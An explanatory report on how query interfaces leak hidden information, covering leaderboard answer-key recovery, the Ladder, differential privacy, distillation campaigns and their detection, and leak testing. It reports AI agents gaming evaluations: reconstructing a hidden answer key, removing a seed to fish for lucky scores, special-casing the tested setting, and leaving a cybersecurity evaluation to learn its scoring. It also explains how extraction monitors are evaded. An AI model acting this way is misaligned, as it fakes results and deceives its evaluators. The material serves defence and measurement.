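The *EdgeBench* agent described at the start of this report used per-case errors in this way to rebuild the hidden answers to a fluid-flow task. It treated the absolute error on each case as an equation. It may have needed more than 400 submissions because each case contained many hidden values.

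*EdgeBench* reported this case in July 2026 as a development finding, not an official result. The case came from a deliberate search for weaknesses while the benchmark was being built, and the affected tasks were revised or excluded. It shows that an agent can recover an answer key without being told to, but not how often agents do so.

Some agents raised their scores without learning any answers. In a task based on the game NetHack, one agent removed a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of a lucky high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. In another task, the judge tested a simulated walking robot on a single random seed. One run scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials.

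Making many submissions isn't proof of cheating. On a task about gravitational waves, an agent running GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours. It used separate scores for each part of its analysis to find and improve the weakest part, which is what the feedback was for.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) gives a rough estimate of how common answer search is. It reports 4,800 runs in which agents using two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, could check their current answers against the hidden solution as often as they liked. The researchers flagged a run as likely answer search if the agent called the scoring tool at least five times and, for at least half of the repeat calls, had only edited files and run no code since the previous call. They flagged 210 runs, or 4.4%.

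| Task | Hidden answers | Flagged, Qwen | Flagged, Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redshifts of galaxies | 20 numbers | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Folding of RNA | 300 structures | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Types of DNA region | 613 yes-or-no labels | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Astronomy questions | 152 multiple-choice answers | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Even the flagged runs were far from efficient at extracting the answers. The most extreme ones called the tool up to 111 times on the redshift task while adjusting the last step of their calculation. The score on that task depends on the sum of squared errors, so if the tool returned exact scores, 22 well-chosen calls would have been enough to determine all 20 hidden numbers.

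The rule can miss an agent that writes a program to produce each new guess, and it can flag an agent that is only correcting mistakes by hand. The runs also lasted at most 20 minutes, compared with at least 12 hours in *EdgeBench*, so the rate could be higher for stronger models with more time. Still, most agents with free access to a scoring tool did not use it to search for the answers, so the fluid-flow case looks like an exception.

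### Reconstruction from noisy sums

An organiser can make scores less revealing by adding noise. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much noise this takes for a database that holds one hidden bit about each of n people. The asker names a group and learns how many of its members have a hidden bit of 1, with an error of at most E.

An accuracy score gives the same kind of information. If a participant answers "yes" for one group of questions and "no" for the rest, the number of correct answers is the total number of "no" labels, minus the size of the group, plus twice the number of "yes" labels in that group.

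Suppose first that the asker can query every possible group, and then chooses any set of bits that fits all the answers to within E. Consider the people who have a 1 in this reconstruction but a 0 in reality. The reconstructed and true totals for that group differ by its full size, and both lie within E of the reported answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a false 0. The reconstruction has at most 4E errors in total, or 100 out of 1,000 if E is 25. Only noise proportional to the size of the database can prevent this. However, the asker would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ queries for a database of 1,000 people.

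Much less noise is enough to protect the bits when an attacker can make only a realistic number of queries. Dinur and Nissim's practical attack queries somewhat more than n random groups of bits, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find bits that fit the answers. It recovers nearly all the bits if the noise is well below √n, but fails if the noise is about √n or more.

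Random groups expose a wrong reconstruction only through chance differences between its totals and the true ones. If the reconstruction is wrong about m people, a random group includes each of them with probability 1/2, so the two totals typically differ by at least about √m/2. For 100 errors, that is 5 people. Noise of 1 person can't hide such a difference over many queries, but noise of 32 people (about √1,000) can hide the difference even if the reconstruction is wrong about all 1,000 people. Far more queries could still overcome this noise, so a privacy guarantee has to relate the noise to the number of queries.

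Rounding is a poor substitute for random noise because the attacker can predict it. Suppose the server rounds accuracy on 1,000 binary labels to the nearest whole percentage, and a participant has a submission that scores 53%. The opposite answers then score 47%. Changing the answers one by one turns the first submission into the second, and a binary search over the intermediate versions takes about ten submissions to find a single change that lowers the rounded score from 51% to 50%. After that change, exactly 504 answers are correct. Changing any one answer now raises the rounded score to 51% if the new answer is right and leaves it at 50% if it is wrong, so the participant can recover each label with one submission, as with unrounded scores.

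### Adaptive queries and honest scores

Organisers also use scores to estimate how well a method will work on new cases. *Adaptive data analysis* studies how long those estimates stay accurate when each query can depend on earlier answers.

If participants fixed 10²⁰ submissions before seeing any scores, a test of 10,000 cases would measure the accuracy of all of them to within 5 percentage points with a probability of 96%. When participants adapt their submissions to earlier scores, the plain accuracy can be badly wrong after about as many submissions as there are labels, as the boosting attack shows.

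An organiser might return something other than the plain accuracy, but *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves a limit on any such method. The organiser holds n records from a population, and the analyst asks what share of the population has some yes-or-no property. No efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries of this kind. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern encryption depends on them.

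Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit to about n² queries in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2015). This nearly matches an efficient method by Cynthia Dwork and others, which can answer about n² queries. For 1,000 records, the limit is roughly a million queries, ignoring constant factors.

The proofs of these limits on the organiser work by extracting the organiser's records. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst uses about n² queries to identify one record, excludes it from later queries and repeats. Once only a few records remain unknown, the organiser has almost no evidence left, and the analyst can easily find a question that the organiser answers wrongly.

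The method for identifying records comes from piracy protection. A *fingerprinting code* puts different marks in each customer's copy of a film, so that the seller can trace a pirated version to at least one of the pirates, even if several mixed their copies to disguise the marks. In the proof, the organiser's records correspond to the pirates, and the organiser's answers correspond to the pirated film. The analyst encrypts the queries so that the organiser can't see how they treat anyone outside the sample. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code, which works like a series released in episodes, where the seller cuts off each pirate as soon as they are caught. This code catches all n pirates with about n² marks in total, instead of n² for each.

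An efficient organiser who answers this many arbitrary queries accurately therefore reveals nearly all the records. This is a worst case, in which the analyst knows the population the records come from and designs every query for the attack. The records also need enough features that the sample can't cover every possible combination, so the theorems don't imply that an ordinary leaderboard fails after n² submissions.

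### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's answer is a leaderboard that usually returns nothing new. They call it the Ladder. The organiser first chooses a margin, η, and then does the following for each submission:

1. Compute its accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the participant's displayed score by more than η, display the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

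With a margin of 2 percentage points, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Accuracy | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 60% |
| 4 | 62.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 62% |

The participant sees the same score for the second and third submissions, even though the second was better than the first and the third was worse. Testing one label at a time fails because a single label changes the accuracy by much less than the margin. The trick for defeating rounding also fails, because each boundary can be crossed only once.

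Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score stays close to the true accuracy of the participant's best submission so far. After k submissions, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability, whatever strategy the participant uses. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, many more submissions barely weaken the guarantee. They also prove that no leaderboard can reduce the error below order √(log k/n).

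In their proof, Blum and Hardt count the possible histories. With a margin of 5 points, the displayed score can rise at most 20 times between 0% and 100%, and the timing of the rises determines the whole history. Over 1,000 submissions, there are fewer than 2²⁰⁰ histories. They then treat every submission that could occur in any of these histories as if the participant had fixed it in advance, so that they can apply the much stronger non-adaptive bound.

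The same counting bound limits label recovery. With 2²⁰⁰ possible histories, a participant has at most a 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ chance of recovering all 1,000 random labels, though they can still improve their score by guessing.

The hardness results don't rule out the Ladder because they concern methods that answer every query accurately. The Ladder gives a new accuracy estimate only when a submission is clearly better than the last displayed score. Otherwise, it repeats that score, which reveals little about the new submission. This is enough to rank participants, but they can't learn how much worse a failed submission was.

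In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 labels, a version of the boosting attack adapted to the Ladder gained no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, through the Ladder, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest rankings but doesn't test how well it prevents overfitting.

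Under Zheng's version of the bound, the Ladder's guarantee requires about 25,000 test labels to keep the displayed score within 10 percentage points over 1,000 submissions, with a 5% risk of failure. Zheng notes that nobody has found an attack that reaches this bound, so the Ladder may do better in practice.

Blum and Hardt also offered a version that sets its own margin, and Zheng broke it. This version reduces the margin when a new submission differs from the best one in only a few answers. Zheng started with half "yes" and half "no" answers, then swapped one "yes" with one "no" in each submission. Each swap changes two answers, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 labels. If the swap corrects both answers, the gain of two labels exceeds the margin, so the displayed score rises and the attacker keeps the swap.

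### What extra accounts do

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. Zheng proves that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. In the example above, ten accounts raise the required number of labels from 25,000 to about 220,000. If an attacker opens a new account for every submission, there is never an earlier score to beat, so the Ladder displays a new score each time. It then behaves like an ordinary leaderboard, and the boosting attack works again.

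Additional accounts also increase the number of possible histories. With a 5-point margin and 1,000 submissions per account, six accounts allow up to about 2¹²⁰⁰ histories. That is more than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, so counting alone no longer rules out full recovery.

An attacker with two accounts can recover the hidden labels from a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks. In Zheng's attack, the two accounts submit answers that differ in one label, and their ranks show which is right. The lower-ranked account then submits the higher-ranked account's answers with another label changed, and overtakes it only if the change is correct. Repeating this for every label takes about one submission per label, the same as with exact scores.

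Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each position on the leaderboard rather than for each team. The organiser compares every submission with the positions from the top down, whichever account it comes from. This version doesn't rely on each participant having only one account.

### Measuring leakage by the length of the transcript

The Ladder works because it returns little feedback. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) generalises this idea by defining leakage as the number of bits needed to write down all the feedback. A yes-or-no verdict adds 1 bit, an exact accuracy on 1,000 labels adds 9.97, and a score stored as a standard double-precision number adds 64. The total, k, is an upper limit on what the asker can have learned.

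Gallego's theorem, published in August 2026, states that, with probability at least 1 − β, no submission's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N),

where N is the number of test cases, drawn independently, and B is the range of possible scores. It holds for every strategy. For 1,000 cases and a 5% risk, it gives:

| Feedback | Bits | Largest possible inflation |
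|---|---|---|
| 10 yes-or-no verdicts | 10 | 7 percentage points |
| 10 exact accuracies | 100 | 19 points |
| 100 exact accuracies | 997 | 59 points |

After 100 exact accuracies, the theorem can't distinguish a genuinely good submission from one that has memorised part of the key.

Gallego applied the bound to experiments in which Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for graphics processors. Each model revised its program over 10 to 15 rounds, and the system kept a revision only if it scored better on a few test settings. Of 53 programs that clearly improved on those settings, 16 showed no real gain on a setting the search had never measured. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate code path for the tested setting. The program became 8.14 times as fast on that setting but ran more slowly than the original on the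 new one.

For ten rounds on three test settings, the bound exceeds the entire range of scores even if each round returns only 1 bit. Gallego calculates that certifying the result to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings with 1-bit feedback and about 67,000 with the 1,920 bits the system returned. The second figure assumes the amount of feedback stays fixed as settings are added. If the system kept reporting a separate decimal for each setting, the feedback would grow in proportion to the test, and no number of settings would be enough.

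Gallego also proves that the bound can't be much tighter in general, using an attack that needs only yes-or-no comparisons. Suppose a program can recognise which of 250 equally common groups a test case belongs to. The attacker pairs up the groups and, for each pair, compares a neutral program with one that does better on the first group and equally worse on the second. The answer shows which group happens to be more common in the test. The final program favours the more common group in every pair, which raises its measured score but leaves its true average unchanged. With 1,000 cases and the largest possible difference in performance, 125 comparisons inflate the score by about 14 percentage points, and the bound is 21.

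## Limiting what an interface gives away

An operator can protect a hidden target by making each answer reveal less or by giving fewer answers. Either change also makes the service less useful, so a good control greatly increases the number of queries an attacker needs while making the service only slightly less useful to honest users.

### Fewer fields and coarser numbers

Removing a field from the output lowers the maximum amount of information an answer can carry. A count with 1,000 possible values, for example, can add as much as 10 bits to each answer. Removing the field doesn't help if callers can work it out from the rest of the answer, as they can work out a word count from the text.

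Rounding scores lowers the maximum information per answer in the same way. A score with 1,024 possible values carries at most ten bits, while one rounded to "high" or "low" carries at most one. Extracting 1,000 random bits therefore takes at least 100 answers with the full score and at least 1,000 with the rounded one.

The number of queries an attacker actually needs may rise by more or less than that. It rises far more if the one remaining bit shows only whether a guess is right, as with the PIN that took up to 9,999 guesses. But rounding leaderboard scores to whole percentages added only about ten submissions to the thousand that the attacker in the previous section needed, although the Ladder blocks that attack.

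### Noise

If a server adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat the query and average the answers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10. An honest user who asks once gets the full error, but the average of n answers has a standard deviation of only 10/√n, which is 1 after 100 queries and 0.1 after 10,000. With ten times as much noise, the attacker needs a hundred times as many queries for the same precision, but enough repeats will always overcome the noise.

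Storing each noisy answer and reusing it prevents this only if the server also recognises reworded questions that amount to the same thing.

Adding noise can undo rounding. If a hidden value is 50.3, a server that rounds to whole numbers always returns 50. If the server first adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, it returns 51 in 30% of cases and 50 in the rest. The average of many answers is close to 50.3, so an attacker can recover the decimal that rounding alone would have hidden.

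When the answers are text, adding noise means changing the model's choice of words. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the attacker trains the student model further. The defence they tested also lowered the protected model's performance by 10%, 30% or 86%, depending on how strongly it was applied.

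### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* guarantees a limit on how much any one person's record can affect a system's answers. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. A system is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one record, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. Here ε measures privacy loss, not an error rate.

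If ε is 0.01, one person's record can make an output at most about 1% more likely. A server that counts how many people have a disease can achieve this by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 100 people. In a database of a million people, that changes the percentage with the disease by about 0.01 points. On a benchmark with 1,000 labels, the same noise would change the accuracy by about 10 points, making the score nearly useless.

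The guarantee weakens with every answer, and *composition* rules give the total loss. Under the basic rule, k answers that are each ε-differentially private have a total loss of at most kε. The advanced rule allows a small probability δ that the loss exceeds the stated limit, and gives a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows only with √k because the evidence from different answers partly cancels out. Both rules cover adaptive queries. The table uses an ε of 0.01 per answer and a δ of one in a million. The last column applies the better of the two rules to someone who starts out 50% sure that a particular person has the disease.

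| Answers | Total ε, basic rule | Total ε, advanced rule | Highest the 50% can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 52% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.26 | 99.8% |

The advanced rule gives the smaller total after about 28 answers. To keep the total at 1 across 10,000 answers, the server would need to add noise of about 10,000 people to each answer under the basic rule, but only about 540 under the advanced rule.

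Differential privacy suits individual records because a useful statistic hardly depends on any one of them, but it doesn't suit a secret that has to affect the answer, such as a system prompt. To hide a system prompt this way, an operator would have to make the model's replies nearly the same under any other prompt. With an ε of 0.01, a reply that appears 50% of the time under one prompt would have to appear between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time under every other, so the prompt would have almost no effect. For a prompt to raise the probability of a reply from 1% to 90%, ε must be at least 4.5, and a single reply can then multiply the odds in favour of that prompt by 90. A model's parameters pose the same problem, since nobody would pay for a model that answered like any other.

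### Budgets, delays and refusals

A query budget limits total leakage only if the leakage per query is also limited. Suppose an operator wants to keep the chance of guessing a 128-bit key below one in a million. By the counting bound, the operator can safely give 108 one-bit answers but only 10 ten-bit answers.

Delays make an attack take longer but don't reduce the number of queries it needs. At one query per minute, copying an agent skill with 82 queries takes less than an hour and a half. Two million queries, the upper limit for finding the hidden size of OpenAI's ada model in 2024, would take 3.8 years. If the target changes regularly, a delay also limits how many queries an attacker can make against each version. At the same rate, an attacker can make at most 1,440 queries against a password that changes daily before having to start again, but a company can't replace its model every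 day.

Refusing suspicious queries increases the number an attacker must send by about the share refused. The detector that flagged 6.7% of SkillClone's queries would raise the number needed from 82 to about 88. If the operator instead closed an account at its first flag, the attacker would need about seven accounts, assuming that flags are independent. Refusals can also leak information. If a system refuses only when a guess is close to the secret, the attacker learns from the refusal that the guess is close.

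### Why pooled accounts defeat a budget

AI providers usually count queries per account, but every account reaches the same model. If each account gets 100 queries, a group that needs 10,000 can open 100 accounts and combine the answers. A cash machine, by contrast, counts wrong PIN guesses against the card, so the limit is the same however many people guess.

A limit on the total number of queries from all users would close this gap, but it would also shut out honest customers. A million customers who send 100 queries each send 100 million queries in total, far more than many attacks need.

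Providers report pooling on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic described a proxy network (a business that resells access) that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic linked accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

Closing linked accounts may only move the traffic to other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and quickly switched to a second pool after a ban. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit on each account could have slowed it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) contrasts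 it with another campaign that Anthropic reported, which passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Any limit low enough to stop that campaign would also stop ordinary customers.

### Detecting extraction from the queries

If payment and network details don't link the accounts, a provider has only the queries to examine. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared batches of 1,500 queries with earlier legitimate traffic. Their detector turns each query into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how far the batch as a whole differs from that traffic.

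| Attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector needs large batches. In a test on five of the fourteen combinations of attack and honest traffic, it caught 74.4% of batches with 5% attack queries when each batch held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. Older methods did worse overall. One caught 70.5% of batches with 5% attack queries but also flagged 14.2% of honest batches. Another, PRADA, was designed to detect attacks on image models. In its original form, it flagged honest users about as often as attackers (51.6% and 49.0%).

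Detection seems to be harder on real traffic. Khilar ran the same type of detector on about a million real chat messages, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. The actual false alarm rate was 11.6%, and the detector caught 60% of the campaigns that collected answers to a set of mathematics problems. Honest users' interests change from week to week, and groups of them often ask about the same thing, as when hundreds of students have the same homework.

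Khilar therefore built detectors that look for groups of accounts whose topics shift together, and tested three of them on 17 later weeks of traffic not used in their design. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none more active than a typical user's. The false alarm rate was about 2%.

| What the accounts did | Best detector | Other two |
|---|---|---|
| Sent questions from a mathematics dataset | 100% | 86% and 97% |
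| Did the same, with half ordinary questions mixed in | 57% | 0% |
| Sent real users' questions, chosen to favour mathematics | 4% | 0% |
| Tested the model honestly on a benchmark, from ten accounts | 100% | 87% and 97% |

In earlier weeks, detectors that examined one account at a time had caught at most 1% of campaigns.

These results don't carry over to a large provider. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those that Khilar monitored, whereas 50 attacking accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. An attacker who starts slowly can also contaminate the traffic that a detector treats as normal. Such contamination cut the best detector's success from 98% to 32%.

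Some campaigns will usually evade any detector of this kind. Suppose groups of honest users who behave exactly like the campaign appear in 20% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. Khilar's bound is the false alarm rate divided by the share of weeks with such groups, so the provider can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. A campaign that passes on real customers' requests may come close to this case.

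Monitoring can still raise the number of queries an attacker needs. If half of the queries are only cover, the attack takes twice as many. Khilar also calculated how many useful queries an attacker could hide. If 1.48% of honest queries fall in the area the attacker wants, about 291 of 19,680 queries over 12 weeks would fall there even without an attack. The attacker could add only about 51 more before an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch would be expected to notice. Hiding twice as many useful queries would take four times the traffic.

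In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a student model at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. That figure comes from one small student model and one mathematics benchmark.

### What providers report, and the cost to honest users

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, they include controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The estimate presumably leaves out campaigns that Anthropic has not detected.

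OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports internal tests in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning. The average success rate was 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If attempts were independent, one success would take an average of about 500 attempts instead of about two.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even a rate of 0.1% would wrongly block 100,000 requests a day on a service that receives 100 million honest ones.

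False alarms can also outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose one batch in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches every attack but flags 0.3% of honest batches, the rate Liu and colleagues measured. About three of every four alarms would be false.

These measures burden some honest users more than others. Khilar's detectors flagged honest benchmark testing about as often as distillation, so researchers and companies that compare models are especially likely to trigger them. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that some developers have permission to distil a model, which makes it hard to guard against unauthorised distillation without also discouraging the legitimate kind.

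### Routes outside the interface

A budget works only if it counts every route to the target. If a bank allows three guesses at a PIN at the cash machine, three more in its app and three more by telephone, a thief gets nine. Likewise, the total ε in differential privacy must include every answer about the same records, whoever receives it.

People can often reach an AI model through several routes. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes campaigns that spread requests over providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. A query limit on one platform doesn't cover what the same group collects through another. According to Anthropic's September report, some companies also buy saved conversations from resellers, which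 gives them a model's answers without querying it themselves.

Hidden information may also be reachable by a route the operator never meant to open. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues disclosed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that a design flaw had exposed the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same month, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had gone outside a cybersecurity evaluation they were taking, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored.

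## Testing whether a restriction holds

An operator who has rounded the scores, capped the queries or told a model to keep a secret still has to test whether the restriction works. A tester can show that it fails by recovering the hidden target once, but showing that it works is much harder, because few tests can try every permitted input and an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak.

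### Setting up the test

The tester should first write down what information is hidden, which inputs are permitted, what the interface returns and how many queries are allowed. Without these details, "we found no leak" could mean that nobody recovered the whole hidden text in 20 queries, or that 10,000 queries revealed nothing about any part of it.

The tester next plants a *canary*, a secret created for the test. Because the tester knows the canary, they won't mistake an answer the model made up for a real leak. Zheng and colleagues had no such check when they extracted what seemed to be the system prompts of 41 commercial models. A long random canary is also almost impossible to guess, and nobody is harmed if it leaks.

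In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) fine-tuned open models to memorise canaries (16-character codes for fictitious projects), then trained each model to refuse requests for the codes. A program searched every reply for the full code, ignoring spaces and punctuation. It also decoded any base64, a common way of encoding data as text.

A test also needs a control that lacks the secret. Feng and Stiller sent 65,536 prompts to models that had never seen the codes, and no reply contained one. The control matters more for short secrets, which an attacker can often guess. If an attack recovers a one-digit secret in 18 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 27%. The lower end is only just above the 10% that guessing would achieve.

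A second control should confirm that the system still holds the secret. Feng and Stiller didn't separately check this for the models that leaked nothing, so some may have looked secure because they no longer stored the code.

The tester should use both a fixed list of queries and adaptive queries, because neither is always stronger. Adaptive queries helped Fairoze and colleagues against Claude Opus 4.6 but did worse than fixed ones against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

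The tester can also give an attack information that a real attacker wouldn't have. Feng and Stiller's adaptive search kept the prompts whose replies shared the longest run of characters with the code, which only someone who knew the code could measure. Even with this help, the search recovered only 18% of the codes within 16 queries each, and 49% within 256. A tester who stopped at 16 would have missed the 31% of codes that the search recovered later.

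### What a clean result shows

Suppose each trial independently leaks with probability p. The chance of seeing no leak in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. The leak rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean trials, or 0.1% after 3,000. Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

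If some trials leak, the tester can report an exact interval for the leak rate using Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. For three leaks in 100 trials, the interval is 0.6% to 8.5%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for rare events the lower end is usually zero, because the sample contains none. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a rate that ordinary testing budgets don't reveal. Ruling out a leak rate of one in a million or higher would take about 3 million trials without a leak.

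The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Fairoze and colleagues made 160 direct requests for the secret across their eight models, and no reply disclosed it. By the formula, the leak rate for such requests is at most 1.9%. Yet most of the models leaked heavily when the requests had nothing to do with the secret.

The limit also applies to the average input, but an attacker can choose the worst one. If exactly one of 4,096 prompts always reveals the secret, the average leak rate is 0.024%, well within the limit that 3,000 clean trials would give, but an attacker who knows that prompt needs only one query.

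The trials must be independent too. A model that always picks its most likely token should give the same reply each time, so sending it one prompt 300 times counts as one trial. Similarly, if a tester plants ten canaries, tries 100 prompts on each and recovers none, the sample size for estimating the share of such secrets that would leak is 10, not 1,000, and the upper limit is 26%.

Each query in an adaptive attack depends on the replies before it, so the queries aren't independent trials. The tester can instead count a whole attack on a fresh random canary as one trial. If 300 such attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on that attack's success rate is 1%, though a different attack might still succeed every time.

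### How much a failed attack should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result would be under two hypotheses about a model. Suppose the model produces a harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a common safety benchmark, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it's strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

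Using a more discriminating attack can help far more than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark that has to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the attack also succeeded against 90% of safe systems, its failure would provide no evidence, so an attack's success rate means little unless safe systems are tested as a control.

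The same reasoning applies to the trained decoders that Fairoze and colleagues used. Their best method recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% for guessing. If a tester retrains the decoder for another model and it fails on a fresh secret, the odds that this model leaks as badly as Claude Opus 4.6 fall by a factor of 5.6. Three independent failures lower them by a factor of about 170. Such failures are much weaker evidence against a smaller leak, or against one that the decoder can't read.

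### Leaks that a text search misses

Many privacy tests use a judge, either a person or a model, to check each reply for the secret. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder to infer from Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing which facts about a user were in the model's context, and compared the decoder with such a judge. A method's *advantage* is the share of present facts it flags minus the share of absent facts it flags.

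| Method | Present facts flagged | Absent facts flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the text (DeepSeek-R1) | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |
| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |

A tester who used only the judge would conclude that the texts revealed almost nothing. The judge found facts that the texts repeated, such as a user's four days of leave from work, but missed facts that influenced the writing without appearing in it.

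Part of the difference arises because the decoder flags facts more readily than the judge. When Fairoze and colleagues adjusted it to flag facts only as readily as the judge, it still found 14.0% of the facts that were present, 1.7 times as many as the judge, so it was picking up traces that the judge missed.

A program that searches for an exact canary can miss leaks too. Feng and Stiller's search would miss a code written backwards. It would also miss a reply with 15 of the 16 characters, which would leave an attacker at most 62 possibilities to try for the last letter or digit. Such a search can also report a leak when the model has only repeated a code from the user's own prompt, so Feng and Stiller checked that none of the prompts in their complete test contained the code.

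### Estimating the number of leaked bits

In principle, mutual information covers every kind of trace, whether or not a reader would notice it. In practice, testers usually have to estimate it with a neural network called a *critic*. The critic sees pairs of a secret and a reply, some real and some shuffled so that the reply belongs to a different secret, and learns to score the real pairs higher. A common estimator, MINE, relies on the inequality

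I ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs),

where T is the critic's score and I is the mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The right-hand side can fall far below I if the critic misses a pattern.

For example, suppose the secret is one random bit, and the model writes an email whose greeting and sign-off can each be formal or informal. If the two match when the bit is 1 and differ when it is 0, the email reveals the bit. But the greeting and sign-off are each random on their own, so a critic that scores them separately and adds the scores can't get an estimate above zero.

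*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) therefore treats an estimate near zero only as a failure to detect a leak. Adding a second estimator of the same type doesn't help, because it also gives a lower bound. The inequality also assumes exact averages. With a limited sample, the critic can fit chance patterns, and the estimate may be too high.

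These errors matter when someone uses the estimate to set a query budget. Suppose an attacker needs 100 bits and each answer leaks 0.5 bits, so the attack takes at least 200 queries. If the estimate is only 0.1 bits per answer, the calculated minimum is 1,000. An operator who then allowed 500 queries would think the secret was safe when it might not be.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated leakage with MINE and two other lower-bound methods and used the largest of the three results, which they described as conservative. It is conservative as evidence that a leak exists, but a query limit based on it tends to be too high, because dividing by too small a leakage overstates the minimum number of queries an attack needs.

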